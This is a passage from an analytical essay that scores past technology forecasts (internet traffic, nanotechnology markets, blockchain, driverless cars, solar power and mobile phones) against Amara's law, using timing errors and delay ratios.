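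Long-range traffic forecasts were also too high. In 2001 Lawrence Roberts, a designer of the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, expected traffic to keep quadrupling every year until 2008, according to Caslon. Traffic would then have grown more than 16,000-fold in seven years, compared with 128-fold if it had doubled annually. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, doubted that traffic had ever grown so fast and thought that growth of 80–100% a year was likely to continue. Even Cerf's rate did not last. In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, Odlyzko (2017) described the growth rate as continuing a "long decline", although there were huge potential sources of further demand. Someone who had correctly measured yearly doubling in 1998 and extended it to 2017 would have overestimated traffic.

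## Nanotechnology and blockchain forecasts

Nobody doubts that the internet became important, so people dispute only how far off the internet forecasts were. They still disagree about whether the nanotechnology and blockchain forecasts came true at all, and much of that disagreement is about what to count. Depending on what is counted, the best-known nanotechnology forecast either came true two years early or was too high by a factor of 29.

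Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can have properties they lack in bulk. Public funding for the field clearly boomed. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000, and other countries quickly set up their own. Governments' spending on nanotechnology rose from $432 million in 1997 to almost $3 billion in 2003, according to *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003).

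### A trillion dollars by 2015

The most widely quoted forecast was that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. It came from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in September 2000, whose report appeared in March 2001. Mihail Roco, the foundation official who had proposed the national programme and co-edited the report, said the estimate drew on research already under way at companies in the United States, Japan and Western Europe.

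Descriptions of the trillion dollars have varied. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, an early paper, describes it as the value of products that nanotechnology will affect in 10–15 years. In 2003 Roco wrote of products in which nanotechnology would "play a key role", and in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, Roco (2023) wrote of products for which it is "a condition for competitiveness". A car with one nanoparticle coating fits the first description but probably not the last, since most buyers would likely take the car without the coating.

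In 2003, during the nanotechnology boom, Roco also used the second half of Amara's law, without naming it, to argue that the forecast might be too low. Roco wrote that early estimates for information technology had badly underrated its long-run benefits, and that the same could happen with nanotechnology "at an even more pronounced scale".

Other forecasters soon went higher. Scottish Enterprise, an economic development agency, reported in the mid-2000s that the trillion-dollar forecast had been brought forward from 2015 to 2010. In October 2004 Lux Research, a Boston consultancy, forecast sales of $292 billion in 2009 and $2.6 trillion in 2014. The second figure was 15% of the world's manufacturing output, and Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that it would be accompanied by ten million manufacturing jobs. By July 2008 Lux expected $3.1 trillion in 2015, according to IndustryWeek's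 *Nanotechnology Boom Expected by 2015* (2008). After the recession began, Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) cut the 2015 figure by 21%, to $2.5 trillion.

### Ten cents of nanomaterial in a hundred-dollar drug

These totals are so large because the forecasters counted the full price of any product that contained nanotechnology. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, a critique from about 2007, takes an example from a white paper by Cientifica, another consultancy, in which a $100 dose of a drug might contain ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Cientifica's forecast of $2.95 trillion for 2015 included the full $100. Similarly, Lux's method would count the whole price of every Chevrolet Impala because one of the car's components contained nanoparticles.

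Lux Research explained its method by describing a value chain that runs from raw nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, through intermediate products, such as memory chips, to finished goods, such as phones. It told the US Senate that nanotechnology was ["not a new industry or market"], but it gave the $2.6 trillion figure in the same statement. Most people who repeated the figure left out the explanation.

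Energy Daily reported that the $2.6 trillion consisted of $13 billion for nanomaterials, $742 billion for intermediate products and $1.8 trillion for finished goods. Nanomaterials were therefore half of one per cent of the total. The total also counts some value twice, since the price of a phone includes the price of its chips. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal programme, reported that Lux also had a figure of $920 billion for value added, which avoids this double counting. The council's committee added that it "could not verify the basis for these estimates".

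Counting full prices also makes growth look very fast. When a carmaker adopts a nanoparticle coating for a model, all sales of that model enter the total, although the amount of nanotechnology in use has hardly changed. Lux estimated sales of products using new kinds of nanotechnology at less than $13 billion in 2004 and $147 billion in 2007, an elevenfold rise in three years. The technology itself is very unlikely to have grown nearly that fast.

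The employment figures aren't independent evidence either. Roco forecast two million nanotechnology workers by dividing $1 trillion of sales by an assumed $500,000 per worker, and used the same method to estimate six million workers in 2020. In the passage that Nanowerk quotes, Cientifica misreported the foundation's forecast as 200 million workers, a hundred times too many.

### Did the market reach a trillion dollars?

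In February 2014 the National Science Foundation announced that its $1 trillion target for nanotechnology revenue had been "completed two years earlier than estimated", in a notice that Lab Manager printed as *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. A new survey by Lux put world revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. Reaching the target in 2013 would be a signed timing error of −2 years. The foundation had made the forecast and helped to pay for the survey that confirmed it. This doesn't make the survey wrong, but Lux counted revenue in the way that had produced the trillion-dollar forecasts.

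BCC Research, a market research firm, counts only the nanomaterials, tools and devices themselves. It excludes computer chips and materials that manufacturers were using long before anyone spoke of nanotechnology, such as the carbon black in tyres. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2010) puts the world market for 2010 at $15.7 billion, and the firm noted that other estimates for that year went up to $1 trillion. A later edition, summarised in eLCOSH Nano's *Nanotechnology* (2014), gives $22.9 billion for 2013, the year in which Lux found more than $1 trillion. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021* gives $34.3 billion for 2015, apparently using the same definition.

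There is also an intermediate estimate. In 2023 the American programme commissioned the Parnin Group to add up the revenues of companies that clearly sell nanotechnology products. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) reported $67–83 billion for the United States in 2022, or $268–297 billion with the chip industry included. Roco puts the American share of the world total at about a quarter. If that share applies here too, the worldwide total including chips would be $1.1–1.2 trillion in 2022, and the forecast would have come true about seven years late.

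| What counts | World total | The $1 trillion forecast for 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of products that rely on nanotechnology | over $1 trillion in 2013 | two years early |
| Clearly identified nanotechnology companies, plus chips | about $1.1–1.2 trillion in 2022 | about seven years late |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices only | $34 billion in 2015 | too high by a factor of 29 |

According to Roco, chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres brought in $90 billion in 2010 and about $350 billion in 2020. But chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades and would surely have gone below 100 nanometres without a national nanotechnology programme. Crossing that threshold made an existing industry part of nanotechnology by definition.

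The larger forecasts failed even by the most generous measure. Roco's series, which counts products at full price, gives $1.19 trillion for 2013 and $3 trillion for 2020. Assuming steady growth between those years, the total would have been about $1.36 trillion in 2014 and $1.55 trillion in 2015.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast for | Forecast | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
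| 2001 | National Science Foundation | 2015 | $1.0tn | 0.6 |
| 2004 | Lux | 2014 | $2.6tn | 1.9 |
| about 2007 | Cientifica | 2015 | $2.95tn | 1.9 |
| 2008 | Lux | 2015 | $3.1tn | 2.0 |
| 2009 | Lux | 2015 | $2.5tn | 1.6 |
| 2010 | Lux | 2015 | $2.4tn | 1.5 |

The last forecast in the table comes from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which quoted Lux's figures on its website. Lux had forecast sales of $2.6 trillion for 2014. On the same series, sales reached that level in about 2019, giving a signed timing error of +5 years and a delay ratio of 1.5. Lux was much more accurate over five years than over ten, the reverse of what Amara's law would suggest. Its 2004 forecast for 2009 was $292 billion, only 16% above its later estimate of $251 billion for that year.

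BCC's forecasts are a cleaner test of whether booms raise forecasts, because the firm published one roughly every two years and always looked about five years ahead. The forecast horizon therefore can't explain why some were more accurate than others.

| Published | Forecast for | Forecast | Later estimate | Forecast divided by later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 2008 | $28.7bn | $12.7bn | 2.3 |
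| July 2006 | 2011 | $25.2bn | about $18bn | 1.4 |
| May 2008 | 2013 | $27bn | $22.9bn | 1.2 |
| July 2010 | 2015 | $26bn | $34.3bn | 0.8 |

The estimate for 2011 is interpolated from BCC's figures for 2010 and 2013. BCC's 2010 edition quoted an investment blog that described nanotechnology as one of the "next big things" of the mid-2000s and said the craze had been all but forgotten since 2007. The firm's forecasts were too high by more than a factor of two near the start of the craze and somewhat too low after it. The internet forecasts followed the same pattern, and in both cases the growing amount of sales data may explain part of it. BCC also changed its definition slightly from one edition to the next.

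It is unclear whether the second half of Amara's law holds for nanotechnology. By full product prices, the foundation's forecast for 2015 was too low and Lux's was too high, so there was no single error for the law to describe. By the narrow count, every forecast in the trillions was far too high. Neither count is a good measure of a technology's effect, which is what the law is about. If the ten cents of nanomaterial makes a drug worth $100 a dose when the older version was worth $80, the effect of nanotechnology is $20, two hundred times the narrow figure and a fifth of the broad one. Nobody seems to have measured this effect across the economy, and Roco concedes that the value of the components is hard to separate from that of the products around them. The true figure almost certainly lies between the two counts, but they are too far apart to show whether the forecasts were too high or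 too low.

### Machines that build atom by atom

When the word nanotechnology first became popular, it mostly meant molecular machines that would build almost anything by putting atoms or molecules in place one after another. The engineer Eric Drexler described these machines, called *assemblers*, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering C60, publicly argued that they could not work. Sales figures could not settle that dispute, which was about whether the machines were possible. Nanowerk points out that the market reports left out this kind of nanotechnology because nobody could put a price on it, so readers who thought the trillion-dollar headlines were about tiny robots misunderstood what the figures covered.

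Roco did put dates on something closer to Drexler's idea. According to the National Research Council, he divided nanotechnology products into four generations. Simple coatings and particles began to appear in 2001, and active devices such as transistors and targeted drugs from about 2005. Three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts would follow around 2010. Products made of "molecular nanosystems", in which each molecule has its own structure and job, would arrive around 2015, when researchers would also be designing molecular machines.

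Chemists had built molecular machines by then. In 2013 a group led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester reported one that joined amino acids in a set order, though it was very slow and could make only one short chain. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing molecular machines. So the forecast about research was right and roughly on time.

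In 2023 Roco described the same sequence, with molecular nanosystems arriving after 2015, but as a list of the topics that scientists were publishing on. Papers about molecular systems are much easier to produce than products made of them. If the 2015 date was for products that people could buy, the forecast is unresolved and already at least eleven years too early, unless the definition is stretched to cover existing drugs. No general-purpose assembler exists either. Drexler may be proved right in the long run, but so far the forecasts on record have erred only by being too early.

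### A tenth of world output on blockchains

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add new entries by an agreed procedure, so nobody has to trust one company or government with the master copy. The first widely used blockchain was the one behind the digital currency bitcoin, which started in 2009. Some blockchains are open to anyone, while permissioned blockchains admit only approved members. For several years, large companies mostly wanted the permissioned kind.

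In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts from the computing and communications industries when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" to occur. Answers could range from "it has already happened" to more than twenty years away, or never. One tipping point was the storage of 10% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) on blockchains. According to the forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), the average answer among 816 responses was 2027, and 57.9% expected it by 2025.

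The average leaves out everyone who answered "never", which makes it earlier than the respondents as a group believed, by an amount the Forum did not publish. A minority with very late dates must have pulled the average the other way, since more than half of the respondents expected the event at least two years before the average date. The Department of Justice Canada's *More than Money*, an automatically compiled list of forecasts, omits these qualifications and states that 10% of global GDP will be on a blockchain by 2027.

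Fewer respondents agreed with the blockchain forecast for 2025 than with any other except the appointment of an AI to a company's board. They were most confident about clothing, with 91% expecting a tenth of the world's people to be wearing clothes connected to the internet by 2025. Hardly anyone does, unless smartwatches are counted as clothing. And 81% expected 5% of consumer products to be 3D printed, which has not happened either. The respondents therefore expected many technologies too early, including blockchain.

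Storing GDP on a blockchain has no obvious meaning, because GDP measures a year's production and a blockchain records ownership. The Forum gave only a starting point, a total bitcoin value of about $20 billion, or 0.025% of a world GDP of around $80 trillion. That value was too high, since in September 2015 there were about 14.6 million bitcoins trading at about $240 each, worth $3.5 billion in total. The respondents were asked about a rise to 10% of GDP, which was 400 times the Forum's figure but more than 2,000 times the actual one.

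### Gartner's $3.1 trillion

During the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, the trade site Unlock Blockchain (2017) reported Gartner's forecast that blockchain would generate $176 billion in "business value" for companies by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. Bitcoin's price then fell by about 80% in a year. In July 2019, after the crash and two years of corporate trials, Gartner (2019) repeated both figures.

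In the same announcement, Gartner warned that companies would have to replace 90% of their existing blockchain platforms by 2021. It was therefore forecasting early disappointment followed by a surge, broadly in line with Amara's law. The value would have to grow by 77% a year to rise from $176 billion to $3.1 trillion in five years.

Three months later, Gartner (2019) announced that half of the $3.1 trillion, about $1.55 trillion, would arrive by 2025. That is nearly nine times the July figure for the same year. One number may have been a yearly amount and the other a running total, or someone may have made a mistake. Anyone scoring the forecast for 2025 has to choose between the two figures, and no official statistics on business value exist to compare with either.

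Even the lower version of the forecast, $176 billion of value in a single year, was probably too high. *Stablecoins*, digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar, are the largest use of blockchains apart from cryptocurrencies themselves. About $300 billion of them were in circulation in late 2025. To supply the full $176 billion, each dollar of stablecoin would have had to create 59 cents of value in a year, whereas an issuer that invests its reserves at 4% earns four cents. Other uses would add something, but it is difficult to see where the rest could have come from.

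### The projects that closed and the uses that grew

In 2018 the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a permissioned blockchain on which carriers, ports and customs offices could share shipping documents. Gartner's *Blockchain Technology*, a guide for business customers, forecast that by 2023 blockchains would be used to track $2 trillion of goods and services a year. TradeLens was the project best placed to fulfil this forecast. But in November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they were closing it because they had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed, and it went offline early in 2023. The software had worked well enough, but Maersk's competitors had little reason to build up a platform that Maersk partly controlled.

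The Australian stock exchange (ASX) chose blockchain technology in 2017 to replace CHESS, the system that had settled its share trades since the 1990s. After repeated delays and a critical outside review, ASX stopped the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. TradeLens's owners gave up the same month. A year later, ASX picked a conventional system. Gartner's guide features the exchange's chief information officer, presumably as an example for other companies.

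A year before these closures, Gartner (2022) found that from 2016 to 2021 an average of 45% of chief information officers had no interest in blockchain.

Stablecoins did much better, growing from less than $10 billion at the start of 2020 to about $300 billion in late 2025. People use them mainly to move in and out of cryptocurrencies, but also to send money abroad and to hold dollars in countries where the local currency is losing value. Banks and fund managers have also begun to issue *tokenised assets*, which are ordinary investments, such as government bonds and money-market funds, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. In late 2025 these were estimated to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

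Gartner seems to have anticipated part of this. According to Invest in Blockchain, a website for enthusiasts, it expected various kinds of digital cash to supply nearly a quarter of blockchain's value. It also expected much of the value in the early years to come from permissioned blockchains, which were the ones that closed. Of the website's two examples of digital cash, JP Morgan's coin survived as a service for the bank's own clients, and Facebook abandoned its currency in 2022 without launching it.

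### Prices are not uses

The Forum's measure, the value of all bitcoin as a share of world GDP, has risen considerably toward the forecast 10%. Bitcoin reached about $126,000 in October 2025. With almost 20 million coins in existence, all bitcoin was worth $2.5 trillion, or about 2.1% of a world GDP of roughly $117 trillion. The following month the price dropped below $90,000 and the share fell to about 1.5%. The share fell because the price did, not because anyone had taken assets off a blockchain. At a bitcoin price of about $585,000, the share would reach 10% even if no company used a blockchain.

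The Forum wrote of better property records, self-executing contracts, and financial services for people in poor countries. Stablecoins and tokenised assets are much closer to this than a rise in the price of bitcoin is. Together they were worth about $330 billion in late 2025, or 0.3% of world GDP. Even if that total had doubled in 2026, the share would be about 0.6%, with one year left to reach 10%.

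A defender of the blockchain forecast could still find a definition under which it came true. Stablecoin transfers added up to well over $20 trillion in 2024, or more than a sixth of world GDP. But the same dollar may change hands hundreds of times in a year, often between trading programs. Counting every transfer overstates blockchain's role, much as counting the full value of a Chevrolet overstates nanotechnology's. Commentators similarly cite the value of cryptocurrencies as evidence that businesses are adopting blockchains. In 2022, for example, Gartner wrote about companies using the technology to solve problems, then noted that the cryptocurrency market was worth around $2 trillion.

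### The argument that the long run has not arrived

Defenders of both technologies reply that it is too soon to judge. The same argument would have been right about electric motors in factories. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that the path from discovery to commercial product often takes 20 years or more, and by that standard nanotechnology has only recently had enough time to be judged. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, argues that nanotechnology has already proved useful inside other industries, in chips, new energy technologies and the mRNA vaccines used against COVID-19. In its guide to blockchain, Gartner concedes a prolonged "winter" but calls the coming spring "inevitable".

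Only about four in ten technologies that fall into Gartner's trough seem to recover, so recovery is not inevitable. Gerard complains that people bring up the early internet only to excuse bitcoin's failures, but the comparison is unfavorable to blockchains anyway. About 1.5 billion people were online in 2008, seventeen years after the web opened to the public. Blockchains reached the same age in 2026, and most people still have no reason to use one.

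Gerard prefers a test that goes back to Howard Fosdick, who first sketched the hype cycle. A technology passes if someone can point to a use, in real operation, that would have been impossible without it. Nanotechnology passes because the mRNA in the vaccines is too fragile to reach a cell without its coat of fatty nanoparticles. Blockchain's best candidate is probably the stablecoin held by someone whose bank won't offer a dollar account. Its use for shipping documents and share settlement fails, since both industries carried on with ordinary databases.

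Passing the test shows that a technology is useful, but not that people underestimated it. Showing that they did requires a numerical forecast and a deadline, which for nanotechnology could reasonably be 2031, thirty years after the foundation's forecast. In the late 2010s, the narrow market was projected to grow 18% a year. At that rate, it would be worth about $500 billion in 2031 and would reach $1 trillion in about 2035, twenty years late. The broad total passed $1 trillion long ago, so nothing that happens by 2031 can change that result. An estimate of how much more nanotechnology products are worth than the ones they replaced could settle the matter. If the difference came to over $1 trillion a year by 2031, I would call the early enthusiasts broadly right, and so would others.

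For molecular machines, the figure is one machine on sale that can follow instructions to build a range of products from molecular parts. The National Research Council described Roco's scheme in 2006, and thirty years after that is 2036.

The Forum's blockchain forecast falls due at the end of 2027 and has almost certainly failed, if cryptocurrencies don't count. Gartner's $3.1 trillion forecast falls due in 2030, as does a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that blockchain could add $1.76 trillion to world GDP over a decade. Before 2030, Gartner and PwC should publish how they would measure the results, because their forecasts can't be scored properly otherwise.

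None of these forecasts extends 20 years ahead, so their failure can't refute the second half of the law. But people who expected 10% of world GDP by 2027 presumably expected at least as much by 2035, two decades after the survey. If world GDP grows by 5% a year in money terms, 10% of it will be about $19 trillion in 2035. Stablecoins and tokenised assets would have to grow by 50% a year for ten years to reach that. Stablecoins grew at about that rate in 2025, so it isn't impossible, but very few things have grown that fast for a decade from a base of $300 billion.

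## Driverless cars, solar power and mobile phones

Forecasts about driverless cars, solar power and mobile phones are easier to check than those about nanotechnology and blockchain, where much of the argument is about what to count. People have kept reasonable counts of all three. Companies expected driverless cars too early, which fits Amara's law. But forecasters underestimated solar power and mobile phones even a few years ahead, when under the law they should have overestimated them.

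### The driverless cars that were due by 2021

Between 2015 and 2018, carmakers and technology firms announced dates by which they expected driverless cars to be in use. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected "complete autonomy" in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of driverless taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. The same year the start-up nuTonomy planned to have driverless taxis in ten cities by 2020, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors (GM) said in November 2017 that it would run driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, announced in March 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, which could provide a million trips a day.

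Most of these companies gave up. Uber sold its driverless division in 2020 and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. GM's subsidiary Cruise got much further and was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by June 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and California suspended its permits. GM stopped the service that autumn and shut it down permanently in December 2024.

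*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of them had come true.

Waymo is the main exception to the retreat. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and averaging more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles to correct how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The United States has about 260 million cars, so roughly one in 58,000 was a Waymo.

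The table scores the forecasts generously. It allows any company to fulfil Ford's and nuTonomy's, and ignores the words "at scale" in GM's.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Signed timing error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless taxis | 2016 | 2021 | 2020 | −1 | 0.8 |
| GM: driverless taxis in a big city | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | +3 | 2.5 |
| Tesla: complete autonomy | 2015 | 2017 | not by end of 2025 | at least +8 | at least 5.0 |
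| nuTonomy: ten cities | 2016 | 2020 | 2026 (US only) | +6 | 2.5 |
| Lyft: most of its rides | 2016 | 2021 | not yet | at least +5 | at least 2.0 |
| Waymo: 20,000 cars | 2018 | 2022 | not yet | at least +4 | at least 2.0 |

The first commercial service therefore took between slightly less time than forecast and two and a half times as long, depending on the forecast and how strictly it is read. Wide availability is taking at least twice as long as forecast, though counting Chinese cities, where Baidu runs a similar service, would bring the nuTonomy date forward a little. Someone who said in 2016 that driverless taxis would exist by 2021 was right, but anyone who invested in Ford's programme because of that forecast lost money.

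Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars, the number it announced in 2018, by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Fleet estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 add up to about 1,800 cars, so the fleet has been roughly doubling every year. To meet the plan, it would have to grow about four and a half times in thirteen months. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach 20,000 in early 2029, eleven years after the original announcement. Even then, Waymo would be some way short of a million trips a day, because its cars now average about 18 paid trips a day each and the 2018 announcement implied 50.

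The growth in service has not yet produced profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results as part of a division that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That division includes other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. In California, Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in September, but 47.9% of the miles its cars drove that quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) suggests, among other explanations, that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

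Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo had resumed freeway service only at the end of July, after voluntarily suspending it for more than two months.

### How a sceptic's forecasts did

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He was reacting to what Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, called an immense amount of hype, which had convinced people that truck drivers' jobs, for example, were about to disappear. Most of the predictions name a year before which something will not happen. These are some of those about cars:

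| Prediction | Not before | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Not truly driverless, in Brooks's view, because people help remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in five cities |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" |
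| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% for the first nine months of 2025 |

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. The format of the predictions can't show that he was too optimistic, however. A prediction that something won't happen before 2027 fails only if it happens earlier, so slow sales of electric cars don't count against it. This format therefore makes any sceptic look accurate when the subject is moving slowly. Kott and Perconti's scoring of military forecasts had the opposite limitation, because it could never show that a forecaster had been too pessimistic.

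Only the prediction for 2032 looks wrong. Brooks accepts that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that appeared to meet it, eight years ahead of his date. But he doesn't count the forecast as a plain miss, because the cars need help from remote staff when they get stuck and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He describes the technology fairly, but his defence of the forecast is less convincing, since a passenger who orders a car and rides across the city with nobody in front has what most people meant in 2018 by a driverless taxi.

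Brooks wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. Figures that Hubbard took from California's regulator show 4.9 remote assistance stops per thousand miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The two may not measure the same thing, because a car could ask for advice without stopping. But if the official figure is nearly complete, the cars do almost all of their driving without help.

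Brooks's next prediction is more likely to hold. In January he expected Waymo to be in about ten cities at the end of 2026 and thought it unlikely to reach 50 before 2028. Waymo had reached 15 by October, so it would still have to more than triple its number of cities in a year.

### Solar power came sooner than forecast

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich governments on energy, then projected that capacity would reach 244 gigawatts in 2030. The Economist reported in June 2024 that the world had passed that level in 2016. It took 7 years instead of the projected 21, so the signed timing error is −14 years and the delay ratio is 0.33.

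Amara's law predicts long-run underestimates like this one, but it doesn't explain why the projection was too low almost immediately. Going from 23 to 244 GW in 21 years requires an average of 10.5 GW a year, and the world installed about 17 GW in 2010 alone. The agency was also slow to correct the error. Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher in the Netherlands, has charted its projections of yearly installations against the outcomes. In one edition after another, projected installations stay roughly level from the year of publication, while actual installations keep rising. According to The Economist, installations exceeded the IEA's five-year forecasts by 235% for most of the 2010s.

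The next table compares three of the agency's projections with actual installations, in average gigawatts per year. The actual figures come from yearly capacity totals, and the later ones are approximate because agencies measure capacity in slightly different ways.

| Published | Period | Projected per year | Installed per year | Projected divided by installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2010–2030 | 10.5 GW | 100 GW (to 2023) | 0.1 |
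| 2018 | 2018–2023 | about 100 GW | about 170 GW | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 2022–2027 | about 250 GW | about 335 GW (to 2024) | 0.7 |

The forecasts have improved, but all three are on the same side.

The IEA replies that its long-range outlooks are scenarios based on governments' existing or announced policies, not predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the 2009 figure, because governments later adopted stronger policies. It doesn't apply to the five-year figures from 2018 and 2022, which the agency called forecasts.

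Forecasters had better evidence available in the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total installed since the 1970s. In a 2022 paper on forecasting energy costs, Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from the large economic models that inform climate policy. On average, the models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall of as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection, so it isn't surprising that the same sort of modelling underestimated how many panels people would buy.

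Venture capitalists put a great deal of money into clean-energy start-ups from about 2006 to 2011 and lost much of it. If that was a boom, the 2009 projection is a serious counterexample to the claim that forecasts made during booms tend to predict dates that are too early, because its date was 14 years too late.

### McKinsey's 900,000 mobile phones

The best-known forecast about mobile phones is one the consulting firm McKinsey supposedly made for AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly. In the version given in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey projected in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 subscribers by 2000, but the actual figure was 109 million.

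The story is hard to trace back further than October 1999, when The Economist's *Cutting the cord* reported that AT&T had asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many cellular phones would be in use worldwide at the turn of the century. McKinsey pointed to heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high prices, and forecast about 900,000. Retellings usually lead back to this article, which appeared nearly two decades after the event. A recent newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, keeps the global version and The Economist's list of faults but changes the phones to smartphones. The world had more than 700 million mobile subscribers in 2000, so if the forecast was global, it was too low by a factor of about 800. If it covered only the United States, the factor was 120.

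Without the original study, nobody can say what McKinsey was asked or what it assumed. The date given for the forecast may also be wrong. In a retrospective on the industry's first 15 years, the trade paper RCR Wireless News wrote that many early forecasters expected fewer than a million American subscribers by 1990. That is close enough to 900,000 by 2000 that someone could have confused the two.

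The claim that AT&T left the market because of the forecast is also too simple. When the courts broke up AT&T in 1984, its cellular licences went to the new regional telephone companies, regardless of what its consultants had forecast. In 1993, AT&T agreed to re-enter the market by buying McCaw Cellular for about $12.6 billion.

The trade paper's account is a better basis for a conclusion because it describes many forecasts and doesn't depend on one lost document. Commercial service began in October 1983, and American subscribers passed one million less than four years later. The forecasters who expected fewer than a million by 1990 therefore underestimated growth over a period of less than ten years. If McKinsey's forecast was about the United States, its delay ratio is 0.35, almost the same as the IEA's.

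By the tenth anniversary there were more than 13 million mobile phone subscribers. Industry watchers joked about the old forecasts while publishing new ones that, according to RCR Wireless News, underestimated growth just as badly. Subscriber numbers then grew by about 36% a year to pass 60 million by the fifteenth anniversary. Forecasts for internet shopping and nanotechnology improved once there were several years of sales to learn from, but mobile phone forecasts didn't improve even with ten years of subscriber figures.

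But the first subscriber came much later than people had hoped. Cellular service was expected to make mobile telephones available to a thousand times as many Americans, but its birth "encountered significant delays", according to Davis in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*. AT&T submitted a proposal to the federal regulator in 1971, twelve years before the launch. So an enthusiast in the early 1970s could easily have expected the service too soon, and a consultant in 1980 could easily have greatly underestimated its use.

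### What separates the early forecasts from the late ones

People with a stake in a technology expected more of it than outsiders did. Car executives were more optimistic than Brooks about driverless cars, and the environmental group Greenpeace forecast 921 GW of solar power for 2030 in the same year that the IEA projected 244 GW. The executives' forecasts were less accurate than Brooks's, but Greenpeace was much closer than the IEA, although the world passed even its figure in 2022. If forecasters have something to sell, their numbers are likely to be higher than other people's, but that isn't enough to tell whether the numbers are too high.

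A technology is easier to forecast when it has a measured cost trend. By 2009 solar power had one covering more than thirty years, and the least accurate forecasters had in effect assumed that costs would nearly stop falling. Trend-based forecasts also did better in the collections that Mullins and others scored. Driverless cars had no comparable trend. Companies could report how many miles they had driven and how often a human took over, but each counted differently, and nobody knew how low the takeover rate had to be before a car could do without a driver. Mobile phones were in between, since there were no commercial prices to extend in 1980 but the cost of electronics had been falling for decades.

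Safety approval also seems to matter, especially when a company has to keep earning it. The American regulator took years to approve cellular service, but operators could then add customers without proving anything new. Driverless taxi companies need permission from one state after another, and California has shown twice in three years that it will withdraw it. The products also differ in how good they have to be at first. A phone that drops calls and an inefficient solar panel are still worth having, but a car that drives itself well 99% of the time is dangerous.

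The need for physical construction does not explain why some technologies ran late and others did not. Cellular operators went from a few hundred transmitter sites to 60,000 in about 15 years, and expanding solar power consists almost entirely of construction. Both grew by adding many small, nearly identical units, each of which was useful as soon as it was switched on. A nuclear power station, by contrast, produces nothing until all of it is finished.

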